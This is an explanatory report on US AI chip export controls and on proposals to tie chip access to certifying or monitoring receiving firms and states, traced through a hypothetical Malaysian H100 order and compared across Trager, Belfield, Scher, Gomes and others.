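# Making AI chip and model exports conditional on monitoring or certification of the receiving firm

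## What does it mean to make an AI export conditional on the buyer?

Many governments restrict the export of goods that could help a foreign army or weapons program. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such restrictions to advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. A restriction can be a flat ban, or it can be conditional, allowing exports only if the receiving firm or country has passed some test or lets an outsider monitor how it uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces chip export rules, already imposes such conditions. Some academic proposals go further and would make access to chips the reward for joining an international safety regime.

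### One order, followed through

Suppose that in December 2026 a data center company in Malaysia orders 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips from an American supplier. Before shipping them, the supplier has to find out whether the chip is controlled. Under US rules, that depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at another precision.

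Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists the control thresholds as a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a performance density of 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without the density limit, a buyer could assemble a large system out of many small, efficient chips. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. TPP is a crude measure because it measures peak arithmetic performance and ignores memory, but a supplier can find it on a data sheet.

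American law applies even though the chips are made in Taiwan and would fly straight to Malaysia, because the foreign direct product rule extends American export rules to chips made abroad with American technology. Under the version BIS publishes for advanced chips, a chip can be covered in two ways. It can be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or it can come from a plant whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself the direct product of such technology, whichever country the equipment came from. The rule covers destinations anywhere in the world. An older test in the same regulations depends on how much of a foreign product's value comes from American parts, with a cutoff of 25% for most destinations. The foreign direct product rule depends on how the chip was made, so a chip with no American parts can still be covered.

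That alone does not mean the sale needs an export license, the government's permission for one transaction or a set of transactions. This sale needs one because Malaysia is among five countries to which advanced chips have needed a license since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the buyer had belonged to an American group, the sale could have gone ahead without a license, subject to a reporting duty. Carve-outs like this work much like a license exception, a standing rule that lets a controlled item be exported without an individual license if stated conditions hold.

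The applicant has to name every party to the deal. BIS's *Part 748*, which covers license applications, defines the roles. The purchaser enters into the contract. An intermediate consignee, such as a forwarding agent, takes possession of the goods on the way. The ultimate consignee is the final recipient, and the end user receives and ultimately uses the goods. The Malaysian company is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user. Its customers have no obvious place among these roles. A firm in Shenzhen that rents a thousand of the chips over the internet receives no goods, so on a plain reading of the definition it is not an end user, even though it uses the chips for its own computing.

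BIS usually reviews a license application under either a presumption of approval, which means it grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse, or a presumption of denial, which means the applicant has to supply a reason to grant it. BIS (2023) used both in its October 2023 rule. It presumed denial for shipments to China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. It presumed approval for the remaining destinations that needed a license, except for buyers whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of the embargoed places. BIS can change the presumption without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which has no stated presumption.

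The supplier also has to consider its customer's customers. BIS expects it to hold records of the data center's know-your-customer checks, which establish who the data center's clients are and who owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag to resolve before it ships, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. In that case, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This presumption turns the exporter's duty into a condition on the buyer. The US government has little direct power over a Malaysian firm before the sale, but the firm will struggle to get the chips if it won't disclose its clients.

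The answers on the license application remain binding after the license is granted and the chips arrive. BIS treats them as continuing statements of fact, and a material change in the deal requires a prompt report even after some of the goods have shipped. The data center also needs a new authorization if it later lets companies with Chinese parents use more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 of its 4,000 H100s, even if the chips stay where they are. Diversion is the movement of an exported item to a user or use that the government did not authorize, and the plainest case would be trucking the chips to an unapproved buyer.

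### Country, owner and conduct

The Malaysian order depended on where the chips were going, who backed the buyer, and what the buyer did with the chips. Export rules can use any of these three factors, and each has its own weakness.

Destination is the easiest condition to check because it is on the shipping papers, but a rule based on it treats a careful data center in Kuala Lumpur the same as a smuggler's front company next door. An ownership test can distinguish between firms in the same country, and it works in any country. American rules combined the two before November 2026. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes a license requirement for exports to about 40 countries and a worldwide one for companies whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

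Both tests apply to the party taking delivery, but someone else may be doing the computing. Lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China in the early 2020s. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in neighboring countries. Some of the chips probably went on into China as well, though the article sensibly notes that smuggling has little appeal while renting looks legal.

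A condition on conduct directly addresses the concern about who ends up with the computing power. But it requires someone to know what happens inside a foreign data center for as long as the chips are worth using. A border inspector can't provide that information, and the exporter knows only what its customer chooses to share.

### Certifying and monitoring

Certification is a formal finding that a firm or a state meets a standard, and it holds until it expires or the certifier withdraws it. Monitoring is ongoing checking. Because the two terms often appear together, it is easy to miss that a certificate can remain in force after its holder stops meeting the standard, while monitoring can detect the change.

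Suppose an inspector certifies the Malaysian company in January after finding that none of its clients has a Chinese parent, and in June the company signs a client that does. The January certificate will not reflect the change. Only someone who sees the client list in June, or who can measure who is using the chips, will notice it. American license holders already have a duty to report changed facts. That duty falls between certification and monitoring because it continues after approval but relies on the parties to report against their own interest.

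Monitoring is the stronger guarantee, but firms like it less because a data center that opens its records exposes its clients' business along with its own. Such resistance has defeated inspection schemes before. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. For AI, he suggests starting with a lighter measure, in which the largest data centers would send auditors anonymized reports on how much their chips are in use. Inspections would come later, perhaps limited to randomly chosen chips or racks.

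Monitoring and certification can be combined. A certificate can require its holder to accept inspections, and a holder that refuses them loses the certificate.

### Firms and states

A certifier can also choose whether to assess firms or countries. Firm-level monitoring examines an individual chip buyer, data center operator or AI developer, while jurisdictional certification examines a country's laws and regulators and leaves those regulators to oversee individual firms. The International AI Organization (IAIO), which Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, would mainly certify jurisdictions.

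Belfield also proposes a design of this type, called a Secure Chips Agreement. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of the 1960s, which restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. Under the chip version, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless it complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A state that failed to comply could be let back in if it complied later.

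The United Arab Emirates shows why it matters whether the condition applies to the country or the firm. Belfield names it as a large chip importer that, in 2024, had no effective regulation of frontier AI (the most capable and most expensive models of the day). Under his agreement, every data center in the country could lose access to large quantities of advanced chips until the government had built a regulator. For the Emirates, the American rules of November 2026 apply the condition to firms instead. They require a license for exports there but, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exempt transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. A well-run Emirati company has more control over its own approval than over its country's laws.

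Judging states takes much less work than judging firms, because there are fewer states and the local regulator does the daily checking. But it lets through bad firms in well-governed countries and shuts out good firms in badly governed ones. Judging firms avoids that mistake, but a firm's certificate offers little protection against its own government, which can pressure the firm or seize its chips after the approval.

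### Why chips are the usual lever

Almost every scheme of this kind attaches its conditions to chips, because a chip is a physical object that sits in one place and a regulator can count it. Models are harder to control because anyone who has copied the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can run it.

Advanced AI chips also have few suppliers. Belfield compares their supply chain with the nuclear one. Each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that coordinates its rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Those firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments acting together could set the terms for everyone else. Belfield thinks a useful registry of chip transfers could begin with reports from just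 six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. By an estimate he cites, state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

These figures are from 2024, and the nuclear comparison is slightly mismatched because one side counts makers of a finished good and the other counts suppliers at a step of production. The gap is wide enough that this mismatch probably doesn't matter much. A more serious limit is that concentration helps only until the chips are sold. Diversion starts with the buyers, and there can be thousands of them even if one company makes the chips.

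Even then, the seller has some leverage because chips go out of date quickly. According to Belfield, a new generation can far outperform the last within a few years or even months, so a company at the frontier has to keep buying and can't rely on a stockpile. A buyer that breaks its conditions keeps the chips it has but loses access to the next ones. That threat works well against a firm that plans to compete for a decade, but does little against one that wants chips for a single large job and doesn't expect to order again.

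All of this assumes, as Belfield openly states, that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. The record up to 2024 supported that assumption. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, in a data center drawing five gigawatts. The rush to rent chips in Southeast Asia also suggests that companies could not easily do without them. But Belfield lists several developments that would weaken the case. Larger training runs could stop producing better models, developers could fail to get enough electricity in one place, better algorithms could do the same work on fewer chips, or new methods could spread a training run over many small sites.

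Better algorithms would weaken the American threshold for rented computing. It is fixed at 12 million TPP, so each improvement in efficiency lets a company train a more capable model without crossing it. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, and each cut would bring more ordinary customers under the rule.

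## What have the main proposals suggested?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed early plan for tying AI trade to certification. Under the plan, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies. The plan covers civilian AI, defined as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defense or intelligence. Later proposals would also reward good conduct with access to chips, but they differ on whether to test the country, the data center or the chip itself.

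### Certifying countries

Before the IAIO could certify anyone, states would have to agree on minimum safety standards for AI. The IAIO would turn these into requirements for national regulators, then check whether each country's laws contained the standards and its regulator could enforce them. Trager and colleagues want the examiners to judge results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global rules against money laundering, does when it scores countries on 11 outcomes.

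One proposal sketches a possible standard under which a country would issue three kinds of license. An AI firm would need a license to train models above a certain scale. A separate license would be required for each model that took more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, roughly a twentieth of GPT-4's total. Any data center with more than about 1,000 data center chips would also need a license.

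The Malaysian company with 4,000 H100s on order would need the data center license. It would have to account for the chips it bought, protect the models on its machines from theft, and report customers who trained frontier models. It could not rent chips to an unlicensed AI firm. A regulator would have good reason to care about an order of this size, because 4,000 H100s running at half their peak speed perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Whether a client held a license would matter most under this standard, whereas the American rules of November 2026 depend mainly on where the client's parent company has its headquarters.

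Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries rather than firms, partly to protect trade secrets. An international inspector inside a leading AI company could learn its methods and pass them on, so under their proposal the countries with the most advanced firms would inspect those firms themselves.

Member states would enforce the IAIO's certificates through their own trade laws, since the IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone. A member would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain held a certificate. Trager and colleagues would apply this rule to any AI used in developing a product, so a carmaker that designed its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country could lose its export markets. It is unclear how a customs officer would detect the use of such a model, and they concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

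Members would refuse to export chips and other AI inputs, or AI models and products, to uncertified countries. They could borrow a practice from the groups of states that coordinate exports of weapons technology, whose members agree not to undercut one another, so that a buyer refused by one member can't simply go to another.

International penalties are often weak because each state would rather others bore the burden of imposing them. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that, after some lead time, a country should have to adopt the import and export restrictions in its own law to get a certificate. A member that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbor would then risk losing its own certificate. Cutting off outsiders would become the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. Parts of maritime regulation already work this way. But such an agreement would take more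 political will to launch, and it could collapse quickly. They warn that if an important market left, other members might drop the requirement in turn.

### Monitoring firms for states that cannot

Certifying countries works only where a country has a regulator that can inspect a data center or an AI developer. Trager and colleagues expect the United States and China to build such regulators but think that smaller or poorer states could not. The IAIO would offer those states firm-level monitoring as a service. If Malaysia asked for it, IAIO inspectors would examine the data center and report what they found, and Malaysia would impose any fine or withdraw the license. Malaysia would save the cost of setting up its own inspection agency and keeping it up to date, and it might get its certificate sooner.

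This arrangement depends on the home state acting on what the inspectors find. If inspectors report that a data center is renting chips to unlicensed firms, and the company matters to the local economy, the government may do nothing. Trager and colleagues answer that a state would not fully comply with the standards unless it promptly took enforcement action based on the inspections. The IAIO would also have its own record of the evidence, making it easier to justify refusing a certificate.

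Outside inspection can also help an honest government show that it is complying. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his inspectors to those of an elevator company. He remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator might not be as credible.

One proposal includes two optional ways to link IAIO certification to export controls. In one, a country would need a certificate to receive chips and other advanced AI inputs, but a certified country might still be refused. The proposal expected this because existing controls on AI chips already depended on other considerations. An exporter could also learn little from a certificate for civilian AI about whether the government planned to give the chips to its army.

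The other option ties export permission to monitoring of the firm. The Malaysian company would get its chips only if it accepted inspection by the IAIO or, in one version, by a leading state. Trager and colleagues are wary of this "extraterritorial" application of law, in which one country's rules would govern conduct inside another, and they expect it to be controversial. It might also weaken the IAIO, because a country has less reason to earn a certificate if its firms still have to admit foreign inspectors before they can buy chips. The American rules of November 2026 have since partly adopted this approach without an IAIO, by making access to chips depend on a data center's client records.

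### An agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would make chip exports depend on a country's compliance with safeguards. It would rely on a second institution, the International AI Agency, to write those safeguards and check that countries follow them. Governments would apply the same condition to their own companies, so a developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

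The agency would grow out of work that government AI safety institutes had begun by 2024. The institutes would test new models, build up their international network, and use the AI summits to agree on common safeguards. Monitoring would come next, and at first might only mean checking whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Trial inspections of data centers would come last, possibly much later. The IAEA, on which Belfield bases the agency, was founded in 1957 but had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

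The chip agreement has four phases, and only the last would make access depend on joining the agency. In the first, each advanced chip would get a unique identifier, and a registry would record its transfers from the factory until its destruction. In the second, suppliers would keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it. Auditors would check a random sample of the records. Belfield thinks a sample would probably be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips that a diversion large enough to matter would be hard to hide.

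The third phase adds security features to the chips. Some would confirm where a chip is or let an outside party switch it off. Others would limit how fast chips can exchange data, making them hard to combine into a large training cluster. Exporters could then sell these limited chips to countries they would not trust with ordinary ones. In the fourth phase, members would withhold the newest chips from any state outside the agency.

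This sequence makes political sense for the exporters. The first three phases help the United States and its allies enforce existing controls, so they can begin without deciding whether they want the fourth. Buyers may be less comfortable with the sequence, since each tracking measure they accept makes a later cutoff easier to enforce.

Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling and domestic chipmaking, divides the world into states that may have a technology and states that may not, and could antagonize China. His main reply is that existing export controls already have these effects. He also judged in 2024 that diversion was relatively small. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a later case that makes this less reassuring. According to the US Justice Department, one network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October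 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, more than the Malaysian order but still far too few for the largest training runs.

His reply on China is weaker. He argues that the agreement would be kinder to China than the 2024 controls because China could regain access in return for verified assurances. But he also expects that the agency will most likely consist of American allies and exclude China, which would make it hard for China to regain access through it.

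Like Belfield, O'Keefe relies in *Chips for Peace* (2024) on the lead held by the United States and its democratic allies. His title recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which used the American lead in nuclear technology as the basis for commitments to promote the technology's peaceful uses and reduce its dangers. In *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (2024), Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja discuss how the allies could promote safe AI by regulating its supply chain.

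### A halt led by the United States and China

Another group of proposals would use control over chips to stop the most advanced AI development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, contains a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe, which might take decades. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues had suggested requiring a license. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

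Under Article VI of the draft, chip sales within and between member states have a presumption of approval, while sales to anyone outside have a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment have no presumption of approval, even between members, and each one needs the consensus of an Executive Council. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block a sale. Scher and colleagues explain that chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. They worry that a country could join, build a chip industry with imported machines, and then withdraw.

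Even with a presumption of approval, the buyer would face close supervision. Members would have to notify the coalition's technical body at least 14 days before a transfer and get its approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The Malaysian order is 250 times that size. If Malaysia had joined, the company would probably receive its chips, but it would have to accept continuous on-site monitoring, for example by inspectors or tamper-proof cameras. It could run existing AI models for its customers but could not let them train a new frontier model, whereas the IAIO would allow a licensed customer to train one.

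If Malaysia had stayed out of the coalition, the company would probably not get the chips, but it could still rent computing power in a member state. The American rules of November 2026 treat renting as a gap in the controls. Scher and colleagues accept it because the coalition would already be monitoring the rented chips, though they add that members could ban it if necessary.

The penalties also go beyond withholding the next shipment. If the coalition could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to turn them off. Members could respond to a more serious breach with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with other measures to disrupt the offender's AI development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they propose building up to one in stages.

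*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim but relies less on export decisions. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines export controls with limits on chip production, a global registry, customer checks, and computation ceilings built into the hardware. A buyer who evaded the export check would still have chips that could not exceed the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the hardware measures are not ready for use.

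### Putting the condition in the chip

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would build much of the checking into the hardware. He worries that denying people access to AI pushes them toward smuggled chips and unsupervised suppliers. His alternative builds on American practice. In 2007, BIS created its first validated end-user program, which lets foreign firms approved in advance receive listed items without individual licenses.

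The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 took preapproval further. It divided all countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close American allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It covered the storage of advanced model weights as well as the sale of chips. According to Gomes, it also capped computing power by company and country and included a preapproval program for data centers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, but Gomes takes it as evidence that the US government was willing to make access to chips depend on verifiable compliance.

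Preapproval can serve purposes other than safety. In July 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States continue to develop secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in computing power. An Emirati company could pass every security inspection and still be restricted by that limit, which depends on how much computing power the United States has.

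Gomes proposes a "safety-conditioned export framework" in which governments would ease export restrictions on chipmakers that build tamper-resistant modules into their chips. In principle, the makers could then export these chips almost anywhere, because the modules would limit how even a hostile buyer could use them.

He suggests starting with three rules. The chip would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models could run only on approved machines, which would make unauthorized copies harder to use. The hardware would have to confirm its compliance at regular intervals, and a chip that missed a check would lose some capabilities but not shut down. In places without a permanent internet connection, the chip could hold a license that expires unless renewed.

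American officials want to know who rented the chips in the Malaysian data center, and these rules would not show them. Gomes's training record would contain the amount of computation and the identity of the chips, but a Chinese-owned client and a Malaysian one could leave identical records. The data center would still need to check its customers, and someone would need to verify that it did.

The scheme would also take a long time to cover most chips. Gomes expects the full mechanisms to go mainly into new hardware, while older chips would stay in use for years with limited safeguards or none. He compares this to the phaseout of ozone-depleting chemicals, when governments tolerated a transition of several years. The comparison is partly fair, but a company that wanted to avoid the rules could buy up older chips during the transition.

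A chip that outsiders can restrict may also put off honest buyers, including American allies. Gomes would therefore require several authorities to agree before anyone used the strongest controls. Regional bodies, perhaps under the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, would do some of the verification. If a participant broke the rules, it would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If the breach continued, its certification would be suspended. A serious breach would be referred to an international body, after which states could cut off exports.

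### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who faces the test | Who judges | Standard | Access that follows | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues: certification | A country's AI laws and regulators | The IAIO | Minimum safety standards, in law and in practice | Eligibility for chips and other AI inputs; entry to members' markets | Loss of the certificate, followed by members' trade restrictions |
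| Trager and colleagues: optional monitoring condition | An individual firm | The IAIO or a leading state | The same standards, applied to the firm | Permission to receive exports | Loss of permission; penalties from the home state |
| Belfield | A country | The International AI Agency | The agency's safeguards | Large quantities of the newest chips | No more of those chips until the country complies |
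| Scher and colleagues | A country, and each large chip cluster in it | The coalition's technical body and Executive Council | No training above 10²⁴ operations; continuous monitoring | Presumed approval for members' chip purchases; presumed denial for outsiders | Shutdown of chips that the coalition cannot verify; sanctions; disruption of the project |
| Gomes | The chip and its maker, then the chip's operator | Regional authorities and an international body | Tamper-resistant modules, training records and regular checks | Lighter export restrictions for the maker | Reduced chip capabilities; suspension of certification; export controls |

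## Is a certificate necessary for export, sufficient, or both?

A certificate is necessary for export if the exporting government refuses every buyer that lacks one, and sufficient if the government must approve every buyer that has one. A driving license, for example, is necessary for renting a car but not sufficient, because the rental company can still refuse a licensed driver who has unpaid bills. An export rule can make a certificate necessary, sufficient, both or neither.

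### Four rules and two buyers

| Rule | Certified applicant | Uncertified applicant | What the exporting state can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary only | The state may approve or refuse | No export | Which certified applicants to turn away |
| Sufficient only | Export goes ahead | The state may approve or refuse | Which uncertified applicants to supply |
| Both | Export goes ahead | No export | Nothing about individual sales |
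| Neither | The state may approve or refuse | The state may approve or refuse | Everything; the certificate is at most evidence |

Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen has passed every inspection, but the exporting government distrusts China. A company in Oslo has never applied for a certificate, but Norway is a close ally. If it were free to decide, the government would refuse the Shenzhen company and supply the Oslo one.

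Suppose the government wants to allow chip exports to a company in Oslo that has no certificate and block them to a company in Shenzhen that has one. If a certificate is neither necessary nor sufficient, the government can do both. If it is only necessary, neither company gets chips, because the Oslo company has no certificate and the government can still refuse the Shenzhen company. If it is only sufficient, both companies get chips, because the government must approve the Shenzhen company and can still approve the Oslo one. If it is both, the Shenzhen company gets chips and the Oslo company does not, which is the reverse of what the government wanted.

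The rules also differ in which company has a reason to seek a certificate. Suppose certification would cost a company $10 million in security work and inspections, and the chips would be worth $50 million to it. The certificate is worth getting only if it raises the chance of approval by more than 20 percentage points. In general, a company gains by applying if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

where p₁ is its chance of approval with a certificate, p₀ its chance without one, V the value of the chips and C the cost of certification.

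If a certificate is necessary but not sufficient, no company can get chips without one (p₀ = 0). The Oslo company applies because it would almost certainly get its chips once certified, but the Shenzhen company doesn't because it expects a refusal anyway. If a certificate is sufficient but not necessary, every certified company gets chips (p₁ = 1). Only the Shenzhen company then has much reason to apply, since the Oslo company can already get chips without a certificate. A government that mainly wants to bring distrusted firms under inspection therefore gains little from a certificate that is merely necessary. Making it both necessary and sufficient gives both companies the full incentive to apply.

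The Oslo company can usually buy chips without a US license or a certificate, because Norway is not among the countries where exports need a license. Legal 500 counted roughly 40 such countries before November 2026, and five have been added since. For sales to the Shenzhen company, BIS applies a presumption of denial unless the exporter signs assurances about the sale, and it can refuse a license even if the exporter signs them.

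### What the proposals assume

Trager and colleagues expected IAIO certification to be necessary but not sufficient for export because of the "additional factors" behind existing chip restrictions. They don't list these factors in that passage, but their account of older export control groups suggests that rivalry is one. Members of those groups deny technology to rivals and to countries that fail certain requirements, which are often geopolitical. A safety certificate can't remove the objection that a company is from a rival country, and American officials may worry more about a well-run Chinese AI company than a careless one.

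That was a forecast of how exporters would behave, and later American rules have mostly matched it. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), President Biden's national security adviser said the AI diffusion rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. That aim concerned location, so a company elsewhere could not meet it by passing an inspection.

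The assurances that BIS has required since January 2026 for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China also cover more than the buyer's conduct. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. But the exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers. A Chinese data center that met every requirement placed on it could therefore still be denied chips because the sale would delay an American order.

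Civil aviation, one of the models for the IAIO, shows that governments sometimes treat an international standard as sufficient. According to Trager and colleagues, many countries use the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a baseline and add their own requirements before they admit foreign planes. Chinese law, however, recognizes a foreign flight crew license if the issuing country's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum standards. China can probably do this safely because a competent foreign pilot is no threat to it, whereas the American chip controls are meant to limit a rival's computing power.

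Belfield's wording comes close to making compliance both necessary and sufficient. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, countries that the agency finds compliant "are then permitted" to accumulate large amounts of computing power by buying the newest chips, and other countries are not. He describes access as both a carrot and a stick, which also suggests that a compliant country can expect to get it.

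However, the agreement could lift its own ban on a country without entitling that country to buy chips, because each member could still refuse a sale for other reasons. Belfield describes the agreement's legal effect as a restriction on exports to noncompliant states, which does not oblige anyone to sell to compliant ones. The path back that he offers China is worth much less if the United States can accept China's assurances and still refuse to sell it chips.

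### Rewards short of entitlement

Governments often give a qualified buyer better treatment, such as a presumption of approval, without promising it the chips. Even a smaller improvement in the odds of approval can encourage companies to apply. When BIS moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it forecast in a paperwork estimate that exporters would file about 100 more applications a year.

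The change also meant that the exporter's assurances were no longer strictly necessary, because an application without them faces a presumption of denial that the applicant can in principle overcome.

A government can instead let certified buyers have more chips. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would review license applications for many countries with a presumption of approval until the country had received its allocation, and then with a policy of denial. BIS-approved data center companies got separate allowances. TecEx, a company that sells import services, puts the limit for buyers without approved status at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government could double that limit by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. An approved company could buy up to 320,000 over two years.

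Under those limits, the Malaysian company could have bought its 4,000 H100s without a certificate if it had applied early enough. After about a dozen orders of that size, the country would have reached its limit, and the next buyer would have faced denial no matter how careful it was. A certificate would therefore have been optional for an early, modest order but nearly essential for a very large one. The United States never enforced the diffusion rule, so there is no record of how buyers would have responded.

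Faster review is another possible reward for certification. A slow review can amount to a refusal when chips go out of date within a few years. The October 2023 rules created an exception for some chip sales to China and other embargoed destinations. The exporter notified the US government, which, according to National Law Review, had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a license. A similar deadline for certified buyers would require officials to answer an application, but not to approve it.

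*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that companies with a strong compliance record might earn exemptions from chip licensing if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. The government would give up deciding on each sale in advance in return for better information afterward. That works only if companies report even the transfers that could make them lose the exemption.

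Approval can also expire. For example, two Emirati companies may receive advanced chips without a license only until 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, as Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* notes. An expiry date lets the exporting government cut off a company's supply without proving a breach, but it affects only future deliveries.

A license built into the chip would also let the exporter keep its leverage over chips it has already delivered. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a cryptographic key that unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains a new key. The Malaysian company's 4,000 H100s, working on 16-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would use up a license for 10²⁵ operations in about two months. The company would depend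 on the license provider for as long as it used the chips.

### When several parties have to qualify

Export rules often apply several tests to the same sale. Each test is necessary but not sufficient if the buyer must pass all of them, and sufficient but not necessary if passing any one is enough. The American rules of November 2026 include an alternative of the second kind for Malaysia, where a buyer with an American parent can avoid the license requirement by meeting the reporting duty.

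According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the diffusion rule's broadest approval for data center companies required both high standards of security and trust and a headquarters in a Tier 1 country, the group the rule favored most. A company headquartered in Malaysia, which was outside Tier 1, would have been ineligible even if it matched the best American data center on every security measure.

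The United Arab Emirates faced a similar combination after the United States moved it into a more favored country group in July 2026. BIS (2026) limited the benefits of an important license exception to the Emirati government and approved companies. According to Mondaq, chips can be shipped without a license only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are approved. If even one end user is unapproved, the whole shipment loses the exemption, though the seller can still apply for an ordinary license.

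Requiring approval from every party makes it harder to use a respectable company as a front for someone else. It can also make the rule as a whole much stricter than the test each party faces. If a sale has five parties and each has a 90% chance of qualifying, independently of the others, the chance that all five qualify is only about 59%.

Even then, the test covers only the parties the rule names, and a data center's remote customers are probably not among them. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS therefore added a separate worldwide condition on data centers' customers. The Oslo company's location in an allied country is no longer sufficient, because it needs a license for new chips if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP to companies with Chinese parents.

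A firm's access can also depend on the conduct of others in its country. BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may downgrade their export status or add license requirements. A Norwegian company with perfect records could lose its easy access if its government ignored smuggling by others.

### How much discretion should the exporter keep?

The best argument for making a certificate necessary but not sufficient is that the exporting government can catch a certifier's mistake before the chips leave, since it has much less power afterward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume governments can verify end use and detect diversion after a sale, but do not supply the means to do so. Officials may also have secret intelligence that a certified company is working for a foreign army and be unable to show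 it to the certifier.

Aviation offers a comparison. Trager and colleagues note that the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from Egypt's Sharm el Sheikh airport in 2015, after a charter plane that had taken off from there crashed. Britain made that decision itself, while ICAO's international framework stayed in place.

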